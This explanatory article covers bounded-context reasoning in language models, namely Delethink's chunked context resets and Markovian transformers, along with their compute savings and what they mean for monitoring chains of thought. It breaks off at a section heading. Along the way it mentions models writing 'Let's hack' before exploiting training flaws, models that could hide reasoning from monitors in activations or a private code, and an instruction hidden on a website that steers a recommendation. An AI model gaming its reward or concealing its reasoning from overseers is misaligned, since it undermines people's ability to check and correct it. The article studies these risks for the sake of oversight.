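# Bounded-context reasoning: saving compute and keeping the reasoning readable

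## Why a model's reasoning context is bounded

Bounded-context reasoning lets a language model reason at great length while reading only a fixed amount of its earlier reasoning at any moment. A language model is a program that continues text, and the text it writes as it reasons, before it acts or answers, is called its chain of thought. Developers train some models to write long chains of thought because longer reasoning tends to produce better answers in mathematics, science and programming. These chains can run to tens of thousands of words. Some researchers limit how much of that text the model reads back in order to save compute, while others do so because they want people to be able to rely on the text when they check what the model is doing.

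### Tokens, attention and the cache

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, adding each to the end of its input before producing the next. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) worked with open models whose windows hold 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

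Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets the newest token draw on the earlier ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ZoomR*, set out the steps. The layer turns the token into three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

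$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of all the tokens so far, and $d$ is the length of each vector. Loosely, the query represents the information sought for the current token, the key represents the information available from an earlier token, and the value is the content passed forward. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the system stores them instead of recomputing them. This store is called the KV cache, and the vectors in it are the model's cached activations.

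In attention, token number $t$ compares its query with $t$ keys, including its own, so a text of $T$ tokens needs $1 + 2 + \dots + T = T(T+1)/2$ comparisons. That is 500,500 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000 tokens, about four times as many for twice the length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that one pass through a million-token context takes over a thousand times as much compute as one through 32,000 tokens, although the text is only about 32 times longer.

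That ratio applies only to attention. The rest of the network does the same work for each token however much text came before, so its total compute grows in proportion to length. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Aghajohari and colleagues found that in a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, these other parts use most of the compute below about 32,000 tokens. Attention's quadratic growth therefore matters little for a short answer but a great deal for reasoning that runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

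Memory grows more slowly, in proportion to the text's length, because every token adds one key and one value per attention head in each layer to the cache. Even so, Yang and colleagues calculate that eight answers of 16,000 tokens each, generated side by side on Llama-3.1-8B (a fairly small open model), need over 16 gigabytes for the cache, or about two gigabytes per answer. *Gossamer* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, explains that this costs money because the serving system has to reserve space for each request in the chip's fast memory, so longer reasoning means the same chip can handle fewer requests at a time. The chip must also fetch all the stored keys and values again for every new token, which makes each token slower than the last. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that a chip produces over 30 times fewer tokens per second at a million tokens of context than at 32,000.

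Long documents used to be the main cause of large caches. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) notes that in reasoning models, cache growth now comes mainly from the model's own output. Even a one-line question can therefore produce a large cache.

### Reasoning from the last line only

Suppose a model has to add ten numbers: 7, 12, 5, 20, 9, 14, 3, 18, 6 and 11. It writes one line per step, and each line gives the total so far and the numbers still to add. The fourth line reads "total 44; left 9, 14, 3, 18, 6, 11". The system then deletes everything before that line. The model can still continue, because the fifth step needs only the fourth line. It adds 9 and writes "total 53; left 14, 3, 18, 6, 11". The tenth line gives 105.

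With ordinary reasoning the tenth step would read nine earlier lines, and the ten steps together would read 45. With only the previous line in view they read nine. For a sum of a hundred numbers the figures are 4,950 and 99, so the saving grows with the length of the task. (The lines also get shorter here as the list runs down, which real reasoning has no particular tendency to do.)

In real systems, the model writes much more than a line between deletions. The reasoning between two deletions is called a chunk, each deletion is a context reset, and whatever passes from one chunk to the next is the carryover. In the sum, the carryover is one line of text, but it could also be a written summary or vectors that nobody can read. The full trace is all the text the model wrote, including the parts it can no longer see. An operator may or may not keep it.

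The example also shows how such a scheme can fail. If the fourth line had contained only "total 44", the fifth step would have lacked the information needed to determine what to add. And if someone asked at the end which step first took the total above 50, the answer would be in the full trace but not in the tenth line.

Researchers often call such designs "Markovian", after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. A process has the Markov property when its next state depends on its present state alone, whatever came before:

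$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, s_{t-1}, \dots, s_0) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

Strictly speaking, ordinary reasoning also has this property, as Aghajohari and colleagues point out. If the state is the question plus everything written so far, the next token depends only on that state. But the state grows with every token, and bounded-context reasoning adds a cap on its size.

The word "Markovian" causes some confusion because two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) use it for different designs. *The Markovian Thinker* presents Delethink, a method in which the model reasons in chunks of a few thousand tokens. In each chunk, the model sees the question and the end of the previous chunk, but no earlier reasoning. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), the model writes one short chain of thought and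 then has to answer from that text alone, with the question removed.

### Saving money and making the text count

The two papers differ because their authors have different goals. Aghajohari and colleagues want models to reason for longer, with compute that grows only in proportion to length. Earlier work on reducing compute mostly tried to make models think less, for instance by rewarding shorter solutions or stopping early. In VentureBeat's *New Markovian thinking technique unlocks a path to million token AI*, Aghajohari's co-author Amirhossein Kazemnejad names multi-week reasoning and scientific discovery as the goal, and says that the quadratic growth of compute in ordinary reasoning stands in the way.

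Limiting how much earlier reasoning a model can attend to lowers its accuracy, by an amount that varies a good deal with the method. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of shrinking the cache on a Qwen model. With the full cache, it averaged 57.2% across three tests of science and mathematics. The score fell to 43.0% when the model could attend only to the opening tokens and a window of recent ones, and to 43.7% when summaries replaced the older reasoning. Their own method, which keeps the full cache in slower memory and retrieves passages that look relevant, scored 51.3%. They call their results competitive, though a loss of about six points seems too large for that description. The comparison does show that much of the drop in accuracy comes from losing details that the model later needs.

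Viteri and colleagues instead want the answer to come from the written reasoning, so that a person who reads the text has read what the answer rests on. They cannot be aiming to save compute, because their chains of thought are 50 to 150 tokens long, and attention takes almost no compute at that length. Tamera Lanham had already proposed the wider idea in August 2022, as a research direction called "externalized reasoning oversight", which means overseeing a model through the reasoning it puts into words.

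### Why written reasoning is worth reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the fullest case for this kind of oversight. Its central argument is based on the structure of the transformer. When a model produces a token, information moves up through the layers, and attention also carries it from earlier tokens to later ones, but it never moves down. To get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where further layers can work on it, the model has to write it out as a token and read that token in again.

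If each layer of a 50-layer model performs one step of a calculation, a single pass can complete at most 50 steps that depend on one another. A problem with 500 such steps therefore needs ten passes in a row, and only written tokens can connect the end of one pass to the start of the next. Cached activations can't make this connection, because what a layer stores for one token can reach later tokens only at that layer or above. They can still carry plenty of unwritten information to later tokens, so the number of layers limits the length of a hidden chain of steps but not necessarily how much else stays hidden.

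In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned the argument into a measure of the longest computation a system can run without an interpretable step such as written text. They also connected it to complexity theory. If widely held conjectures are true, circuits with only a few layers can't solve some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, including certain planning problems. This is encouraging for oversight because many of the worst scenarios would require planning. But results of this type describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't be used to determine how elaborate a plan a particular model could form in a single pass.

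The structural argument shows only that long reasoning must pass through tokens. It does not show that people can understand them, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues base their case for readability on training, because models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing and tend to go on using words the way people do. Their "externalized reasoning property" combines the two claims: for hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought." Readability holds only by default because it is a habit from early training and does not follow from the architecture, as the need to write does. Later training could weaken that habit, particularly when it rewards only correct answers.

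The architectural premise still appeared to hold for leading models in 2026. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation depth of its frontier models, including one named Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is OpenAI's statement about its own systems, made in response to concerns about Astra's architecture. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also accepts that standard architectures cannot reason at length without a chain of thought, but it cites Korbak and colleagues for the point and adds little evidence of its own.

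Chains of thought have already revealed misbehaviour by models. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models wrote things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Models may write some of these thoughts down out of habit, without needing to, and may stop if training or circumstances change. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the written reasoning is necessary and how much is habit. They also grant that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and that a model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the rest in its activations.

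### Readable, relied on, complete

People often describe a chain of thought as "transparent" or "faithful" without saying which of at least three properties they mean. The text is readable if a person can follow it. The answer relies on the text if changing the text changes the answer. The text is complete if it contains everything the answer depends on.

The ten-number sum shows that a text can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the model works out 105 within its layers and then writes ten lines that it doesn't use. Anyone can read them, but if someone changes 44 to 54 in the fourth line, the answer is still 105. If the model instead writes its running totals in a private code and uses them, tampering with the code makes the answer wrong, but no reader can follow it. Completeness can fail even when the other two properties hold. For example, a model might recommend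 a supplier and give price and delivery time as its reasons. Both are true and both affected the choice, but so did an instruction hidden on the supplier's website, which the text never mentions and which an overseer most needs to know about.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning that a person can follow the text, and for coverage, meaning that the text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The two scores can change separately. Legibility dropped sharply when the researchers rewrote good reasoning in a code, and coverage fell when they cut out paragraphs, though the remaining text often stayed easy to read. On correct answers to difficult questions, five reasoning models from 2025 scored between 97% and nearly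 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

Those scores are high, but coverage is weaker than completeness. It measures whether the written steps would be enough for a reader, so a model that reached its answer some other way and then wrote out a sound proof would get full marks. Neither score measures whether the model relies on its written reasoning. To test that, Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the chain of thought and checking whether the output changes, and they list this separately from tests of readability. Even when a model relies heavily on the text, the text may not show what happened inside the model. Viteri and colleagues, whose design forces the answer to come from the text, claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

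A context reset chosen to save money may help with some of this, because it removes old text and old cached activations together, so later reasoning starts from the carryover. But the reset saves the same amount whether or not a person can read the carryover, and whether or not the carryover mentions everything that shaped the result. It is therefore unclear which of the three properties a design chosen for its cost provides.

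## How clearing the context in chunks saves compute and memory

Delethink is a good test case because Aghajohari and colleagues designed it solely to save compute and memory. It changes only how much of the model's own reasoning stays in context, not the model's architecture. They use the same procedure to run existing models and to train them.

### From the first token to the 24,000th

In the main setup, a chunk holds at most 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The model starts with only the question. If it hasn't finished after 8,000 tokens, the system stops it, even in mid-sentence, and builds a new prompt from the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000. The model then writes up to 4,000 more tokens, at which point the chunk is full again. The system allows five chunks, so the model can write up to 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens.

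On a problem that uses all five chunks, the model writes tokens 8,001 to 12,000 in the second chunk. Apart from the opening 100 tokens, the earliest token it can see is 4,001 in that chunk, 8,001 in the third and 16,001 in the last. Each passage therefore stays in view for 4,000 to 8,000 tokens after the model writes it, and by the end the model can no longer see about two-thirds of its reasoning.

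Aghajohari and colleagues express this as a change to the rule that turns one state into the next. If $s_t$ is everything the model can see and $a_t$ is the token it writes, then

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s_t \oplus a_t & \text{inside a chunk} \\ s_t[:|q|] \oplus s_t[-m:] \oplus a_t & \text{at a chunk boundary} \end{cases}$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, $q$ is the question with the 100 opening tokens attached, $|q|$ is its length, and $m$ is the number of recent tokens the system carries over. The top line alone describes ordinary reasoning. With chunks of $C$ tokens and at most $I$ chunks, the reasoning can be up to $C + (I-1)(C-m)$ tokens long.

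The system also clears the cache at each chunk boundary, because the model computed the old activations while the deleted text was still in its context. The model then has to read the 4,000 carried tokens again, which also limits what information can pass between chunks without being written down.

### Counting the savings

The table compares the costs when reasoning grows from $n$ to $nS$ tokens. $O(\cdot)$ means "grows in proportion to", and $T_G$ is the time to generate the first $n$ tokens.

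| | Reasoning tokens | Compute | Cache memory | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $n$ | $O(n^2)$ | $O(n)$ | $T_G$ |
| Ordinary reasoning | $nS$ | $O(n^2S^2)$ | $O(nS)$ | $O(T_G S^2)$ |
| Delethink | $nS$ | $O(n^2S)$ | $O(n)$ | $O(T_G S)$ |

The compute column comes from counting attention comparisons. If we ignore the question, a text of $T$ tokens needs about $T^2/2$ comparisons, so one full chunk of 8,000 tokens needs 32 million. Ordinary reasoning of 24,000 tokens needs 288 million, while Delethink covers the same length in five chunks and needs 5 × 32 million, or 160 million. At 96,000 tokens, ordinary reasoning needs about 4.6 billion comparisons, while Delethink uses 23 chunks and needs about 0.74 billion.

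In general, ordinary reasoning takes $S^2$ times as much compute as a single chunk, and Delethink takes $2S - 1$ times as much. The 2025 version of the paper gives the constant in front of $n^2S$ as 2, and the ICLR version gives it as 4. This count supports 2, but compute grows linearly with $S$ either way. A smaller carryover takes less compute because the model rereads less. Carrying over a quarter of each chunk instead of half lowers the constant from 2 to 4/3.

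Delethink saves memory because its cache never holds more than the question and one chunk, however long the reasoning gets. For ordinary reasoning with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the cache for a million tokens would fill the memory of an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The smaller cache also shortens generation time, because Delethink's speed stays constant as the reasoning gets longer. Ordinary reasoning that is $S$ times longer has $S$ times as many tokens to produce at roughly $1/S$ of the speed.

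Delethink must reread the carried tokens after each reset, which offsets some of these savings. In attention, rereading adds only 8 million comparisons per reset, which the 160 million already includes. It matters more in the rest of the network, where ordinary reasoning processes 24,000 tokens and Delethink processes 40,000, of which 16,000 are repeats. At 96,000 tokens of reasoning, Delethink processes 184,000, nearly twice as many as ordinary reasoning.

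Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that, for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two methods need equal amounts of arithmetic at 30,000 to 32,000 tokens. Delethink needs slightly more below that length and 17 times less at a million tokens. Counting only attention comparisons, the saving would be about 63-fold, but repeated work in the other layers offsets much of it.

The main training run, at up to 24,000 tokens, is below the break-even point. Delethink still ran faster there, because moving the cache in and out of memory limits generation speed more than arithmetic does. It generated 8,500 tokens per second on each chip, against 6,000 for ordinary reasoning, which is the source of the "40% faster" in the ICLR abstract. The abstract's 70% memory saving roughly matches the ratio of 8,000 tokens to 24,000. A whole training step was only 13% shorter, at 215 seconds instead of 248.5, partly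 because updating the model took 80 seconds with Delethink and 70 with ordinary reasoning.

All of these figures assume a short question. Aghajohari's co-author Kazemnejad told VentureBeat that the method keeps the whole prompt, including any documents in it, and suggested using it to debug a large codebase. With a prompt that long, the model has to compare every carried token with the entire prompt again after each reset. By the same count as above, Delethink needs more attention comparisons than ordinary reasoning until the reasoning passes $C + 2|q|$ tokens, or 108,000 tokens for a 50,000-token prompt, even if the system keeps the prompt's cache between chunks. The cache still stops growing, so the memory saving remains, but Delethink could use more compute than ordinary reasoning for an agent with a long prompt and only moderately long reasoning.

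### Training a small model in chunks

For their training experiment, Aghajohari and colleagues used R1-Distill 1.5B, a small open model that the company DeepSeek had taught to reason by training it on text from its much larger model, R1. They trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the tokens in its successful attempts more likely. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition mathematics questions with known answers. At each of 1,000 steps, the model tried 128 problems eight times each.

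An attempt earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the token budget and 0 otherwise. The training method then compared it with the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in every chunk of an attempt gets that attempt's score, including chunks that contributed nothing. The reward thus depended only on the outcome, and the researchers also switched off the KL penalty, which would have kept the model's text close to that of the original model.

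They compared Delethink, which had a limit of 24,000 tokens, with ordinary training at 24,000 and 8,000 tokens. The Delethink model scored slightly higher than the ordinary 24,000-token model on competition problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The two models scored about the same on doctoral-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), which the training did not cover. The ordinary 8,000-token model scored 5.5 points lower than Delethink, so the extra length clearly helped.

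In 2025 the team described Delethink as "matching or surpassing" ordinary training. In the ICLR abstract they claim only the same performance, which seems the safer reading. They averaged over 128 answers per question, so luck in sampling the answers accounts for less than half a point. But an AIME set has only 30 questions, and a different 30 could easily change a small lead. They also used AIME 2024 to choose which saved copy of each model to evaluate, then reported results on the same questions.

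With the total still at 24,000 tokens, the model did slightly worse with chunks of 4,000 than with chunks of 8,000. With chunks of 2,000, which carry over only 1,000 tokens, it started from a much lower score and stayed behind throughout training, though it did improve.

The team then raised the limit to 96,000 tokens by allowing 23 chunks instead of five. They trained the same model for another 150 steps on harder problems. The model reached 49% on AIME 2024, using 36,000 tokens on average. It did at least as well as the earlier model when that model was allowed 128,000 tokens.

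The team could not afford to train an ordinary 96,000-token model to compare it with. Instead, they timed single training steps at assumed average lengths and estimated how much compute a full run would take. At an average of roughly 94,000 to 96,000 tokens (they give both figures), ordinary training would take 27 H100-months and Delethink 7, where an H100-month is one chip running for a month. On the eight chips they used, ordinary training would take more than three months and Delethink less than one. The estimate covers only compute, and it is unknown which model would have been better.

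Nobody seems to have published a larger training run with Delethink since. The most similar method replaces the copied text with a written summary. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters to reason, summarise its work, discard the original and continue from the summary. Although the training budget was only 16,000 tokens, the model's score on the November 2025 HMMT problems rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to about 70% with 512,000. This suggests that bounded context can support very long reasoning, but it is little evidence of whether carrying over the last few thousand tokens verbatim would scale as far.

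### Running past the training limit

Aghajohari and colleagues also let their models reason for longer than during training. The ordinary models stopped improving at about their training limits. The Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, and it solved a few AIME 2025 problems only after very long attempts.

Much of this advantage may come from how the model runs and not from how it learned. When the researchers took the model that had received ordinary training and simply ran it in 8,000-token chunks, its score rose by nearly 4 points, almost as much as its entire reinforcement learning had added. Their explanation is that the model never sees more than 8,000 tokens of its own reasoning, so nothing in its input indicates that it has reached the length at which it would normally stop. With 16,000-token chunks the gain was smaller. (They write in the text that it vanished, and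 in a figure caption only that it was smaller.)

Longer reasoning does not help by itself, however. The researchers also tried a method that cuts off the model's answer, adds the word "Wait" and makes it continue with all its earlier reasoning still in context. As they forced the small model to continue more often on AIME 2024, its reasoning grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000 and its accuracy fell steadily. In one case it reached the right answer, confirmed it twice and then switched to a wrong one.

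### Models with no training in chunks

Most of the evidence on Delethink comes from running existing models in chunks without any further training. The ICLR version gives these scores, in per cent, for ordinary reasoning with a limit of 32,000 tokens and then for Delethink:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.2 → 37.6 | 24.2 → 29.7 | 33.7 → 34.6 | 18.8 → 19.9 |
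| R1-Distill 7B | 53.1 → 64.8 | 39.3 → 47.5 | 49.5 → 50.1 | 38.2 → 40.1 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 68.9 → 72.6 | 52.9 → 52.5 | 59.1 → 57.5 | not given |

Delethink's large gains are in competition mathematics with the two smaller models, apparently with a budget of up to 128,000 tokens. The 14B model gained on one mathematics test and lost slightly on the other. The 2025 version of the paper gave the 14B model's ordinary science score as 55.6%, which put Delethink ahead, but a later version gives 59.1%, which puts Delethink behind.

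The team lacked the resources to train anything larger, so to judge whether the method would scale, they tested it without further training on two existing models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open reasoning model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, also an open model. With 16,000-token chunks, Qwen3 matched its ordinary performance and GPT-OSS came close. With 8,000-token chunks, both performed worse than usual. In 2025 the team presented the GPT-OSS result as a sign that the method works on leading models. The ICLR abstract instead claims "no loss in performance" for models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, and the GPT-OSS curves appear only in an appendix.

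Two methods with the same average accuracy can also solve different questions. By majority vote over its answers on GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3 solved 121 questions with both methods and another 18 with each method that it missed with the other. Some of this difference is probably chance, because votes on hard questions can be close, but deleting text does seem to change which questions the model gets right.

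The amount of text a model needs to carry into the next chunk also varies. With 8,000-token chunks, the R1-Distill models scored about the same whether they carried 1,000 tokens or 7,000. Qwen3 scored higher on the mathematics and programming tests when it carried more. According to the paper, Qwen3 was built for much longer contexts, and these tests require longer reasoning than the science questions do.

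*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) provides an independent check, running two untrained models in Delethink's chunks with a limit of 32,000 tokens. On 220 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 16.1% to 17.3% for R1-Distill 1.5B and from 40.4% to 44.6% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These gains are smaller than the best ones that Aghajohari and colleagues report, as one might expect with a much lower limit.

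A model can do better after most of its earlier text is deleted. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that this is because models think better in short contexts, since most of their early training uses short texts. Cao and Xie tested a version of this idea by giving R1-Distill 1.5B a list of 64 unrelated multiplications to solve in order, such as a three-digit number times a two-digit one. With all the earlier text in context, the model got 46.9% right overall but under 5% at the end of the list, even though the last problems were no harder than the first. When the researchers cut the text every 2,048 tokens and kept only 256, as Delethink does, the overall score rose to 70.7%. Old text can evidently lower accuracy just by staying in the context. But this task suits deletion unusually well, because the model needs nothing from its earlier work except its place in the list.

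### When deleted text is needed later

Losing earlier text does more harm in crosswords. Suppose a model fills in OCEAN early on and, 10,000 tokens later, reaches a clue whose answer crosses the E. With ordinary reasoning, it can look back at the word. After a reset, it can use the E only if it rewrote the word within the text that was carried over. Otherwise, it has to solve the first clue again or guess.

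For this reason, Aghajohari and colleagues used crosswords to try to break their method. With untrained models, Delethink scored about the same as ordinary reasoning on 7×7 puzzles but worse on 14×14 puzzles, where Qwen3 did especially badly with 8,000-token chunks.

The paper's explanation is that the grid and its entries can exceed what the carryover holds, but this seems doubtful as the main cause. A 14×14 grid has 196 squares, and a list of the words filled in so far would probably take fewer than 1,000 tokens, while the carryover holds 4,000 or 8,000. More likely, the models had not learned to restate the grid because nothing in their training required it. If so, training on crosswords in chunks might fix the problem, but the researchers did not try it.

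Cao and Xie found the same weakness in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Delethink lowered the Qwen3 model's score from 37.5% to 35.7%. In the attempts the researchers read, the model had often decided how to number the squares and located the goals early in its reasoning, but the carried text left these facts out and the model could hardly recover them. When a second model, trained for the purpose, wrote a summary at each cut, the score rose to 41.6%.

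Most of the favourable results come from competition mathematics, where this problem is rare. A proof tends to move from one intermediate result to the next, and the model can often derive a lost result again from the question. An agent can't always rederive something it learned from a file or a web page, because the fact may not follow from anything still in its context.

### Nobody checked the text for readability

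In both versions of their paper, Aghajohari and colleagues report accuracy, compute, memory, speed, reasoning length, how often models finish within the budget, and how varied their token choices remain during training. They don't measure whether people can follow the text or whether an overseer could use it to detect misbehaviour, and they don't edit the carried text to see whether the answer changes.

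Cao and Xie come a little closer to testing whether summaries keep what an overseer needs. They used a program to extract specific items from the Qwen3 model's mathematical reasoning and check which ones appeared in the summaries. Summaries from an untrained summariser kept 22% of the items, and nearly 30% of the items in those summaries were missing from the reasoning or contradicted it. Training the summariser raised retention to 27% and cut the share of unsupported or contradictory items to about 7%. However, a summary could do well on these measures of retention and accuracy while leaving out the one fact an overseer needs.

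Aghajohari and colleagues print excerpts from two of their trained model's attempts, with the chunk boundaries marked. Both are in ordinary English and mathematical notation, with many false starts and repeated checks. One includes the claim that 4,000 is not in a range starting at 2,021 because 4,000 is less than 2,021. A person can read every word but would struggle to say what the model has established so far.

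Neither excerpt shows the model listing its results before a cut. Kazemnejad told VentureBeat that training forces the model "to carry forward the task-critical state", but in the main setup the model has to do little, because the system copies over the last 4,000 tokens in full. It would have to do more if the carryover were smaller or the task depended on more early facts. The authors speculate that a model might then learn to express broader ideas in fewer tokens, though they think it would take much larger training runs to see this. If that happened, the carried text could become harder for people to read as the model came to depend on it more.

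## How answering from the written reasoning alone makes a model depend on it

Delethink gives the model the question again after every reset, so the model can still answer from the question and ignore its own reasoning. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured how often one of Anthropic's models did something like this. They inserted a mistake into its chain of thought, had it continue from there, then asked for the answer. The answer changed on only 9.6% of questions, even though they judged that over two-thirds of such altered chains of thought contained errors that should have changed it. To address this, they hid some of the material that lets a model bypass its reasoning, and Viteri and colleagues later hid more.

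### Sub-questions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model break a question into simpler sub-questions and answer each in a fresh context that left out the original question. If a sub-question depended on an earlier answer, the model first copied that answer into it. They then gave the model the original question again, along with the sub-questions and answers, and it chose an option. For example, when the question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the sub-questions were when each band formed, the answers were 1996 and 2004, and the model chose yes.

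They tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and elementary science. For comparison, the model also wrote the same kind of sub-questions and answers in one continuous context. All figures except the truncation score are percentages or percentage points:

| | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
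| Accuracy | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Truncation score | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts nearly doubled the truncation score, which is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. Separate contexts also cut the harm from a user's wrong suggestion by more than half, because the suggestion could reach a sub-question only if the model copied it there. But most of the extra sensitivity to mistakes came from the question-and-answer format, which raised it from 9.6% to 28.7% even with everything in one context. Separate contexts added only about five points.

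Reasoning in separate contexts raised accuracy by only 2.1 points over answering directly, compared with 6.3 for ordinary chains of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense on its own, got no answer, and repeated it without fixing it.

Isolation can also make a model look more faithful by losing information. In another test, users described their opinions before asking a question, and the share of answers that did not simply agree with them rose from 4.7% with ordinary chains of thought to 14.7% with separate contexts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as better reasoning, because the sub-questions probably left out the user's views. The model also still saw the whole question in the final step, including any suggestion in it.

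### Taking the question away

Viteri and colleagues remove the question before the final step, so the model's short reasoning text has to convey both the question and how to answer it.

In one of their examples, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The untrained model restated the facts, set up the equation 10x = 120 and stopped. Someone who saw only this text would not know that the question was about a difference. After training, the model divided 120 by 10 to get 12, subtracted 12 from 120 and wrote that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more.

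The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \ln \pi'(a \mid c')$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ is the probability that the trained model assigns to the correct answer $a$ given only its own text $c$, and $\pi'(a \mid c')$ is the corresponding probability for the frozen copy given only its own text $c'$. If these are 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. Unlike Delethink's reward of 1 or 0, this reward gives partial credit to text that makes the correct answer more likely but not certain.

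At each training step, the model writes several texts for the same question. The training method turns their rewards into relative scores, $A$, by the same formula as in the Delethink experiments. The quantity that training tries to reduce has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\ln u_\theta(c \mid q)\, A}_{\text{writing}} \; \underbrace{-\, A}_{\text{reading}} \; + \; \underbrace{0.1\, D_{KL}(u_\theta \,\|\, u')}_{\text{staying close}}$$

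In the first part, $u_\theta(c \mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes text $c$ after reading question $q$. Training makes texts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The second part trains the model as a reader. Since $A$ contains the probability of the correct answer given the text, reducing $-A$ directly raises that probability for every text in the group, including the poor ones. The third part is the KL penalty, measured against the frozen copy $u'$, which discourages the model from writing in a private code.

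The reward formula uses the frozen copy's score as a baseline, but all the texts in a group share that baseline, so subtracting the group's average reward cancels it. In the published algorithm, the update therefore depends only on how the texts compare with one another, and the frozen copy affects training only through the KL penalty.

### The cost in accuracy

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Viteri and colleagues also trained a comparison model with the same settings, except that it could still see the question when it answered. The scores are in per cent:

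| Test | Before training | Question removed | Question kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Arithmetic (adding fifteen numbers) | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

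The model lost 3.6 points on average, but the loss varied widely between tests. It lost 13.2 points on MMLU, far more than the statistical error of about 2.5 points on each score, and 6.2 on GSM8K. The differences on the other three tests are small enough to be due to chance.

Removing the question may not be the only reason for these losses, because changing details of the training method shifted the scores by similar amounts. Without the "reading" term, the model scored 62.2% on GSM8K, close to the 63.3% of the model that kept the question. Another variant, apparently without reward normalisation, scored 62.8% on MMLU. Comparing the best variant for each test with a single version of the model that kept the question would be unfair, since that model might also improve with tuning. But the table doesn't show exactly how much accuracy the model loses without the question.

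The scores before training are also misleadingly low. MMLU questions offer four options, so guessing would get about 25%, more than the untrained model's 21.4%. In a published arithmetic example, the untrained model spent all its tokens on advice about adding numbers in convenient groups and never did the sum. The trained model added one number at a time and reached the correct total, 761. The improvement probably comes more from learning to finish within 50 to 150 tokens and state the result than from reasoning better.

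Results on other models were uneven. With the question removed, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge. On the fifteen-number sums, where Llama had scored almost perfectly, it rose only from 0% to 0.5%.

### Damaging the text

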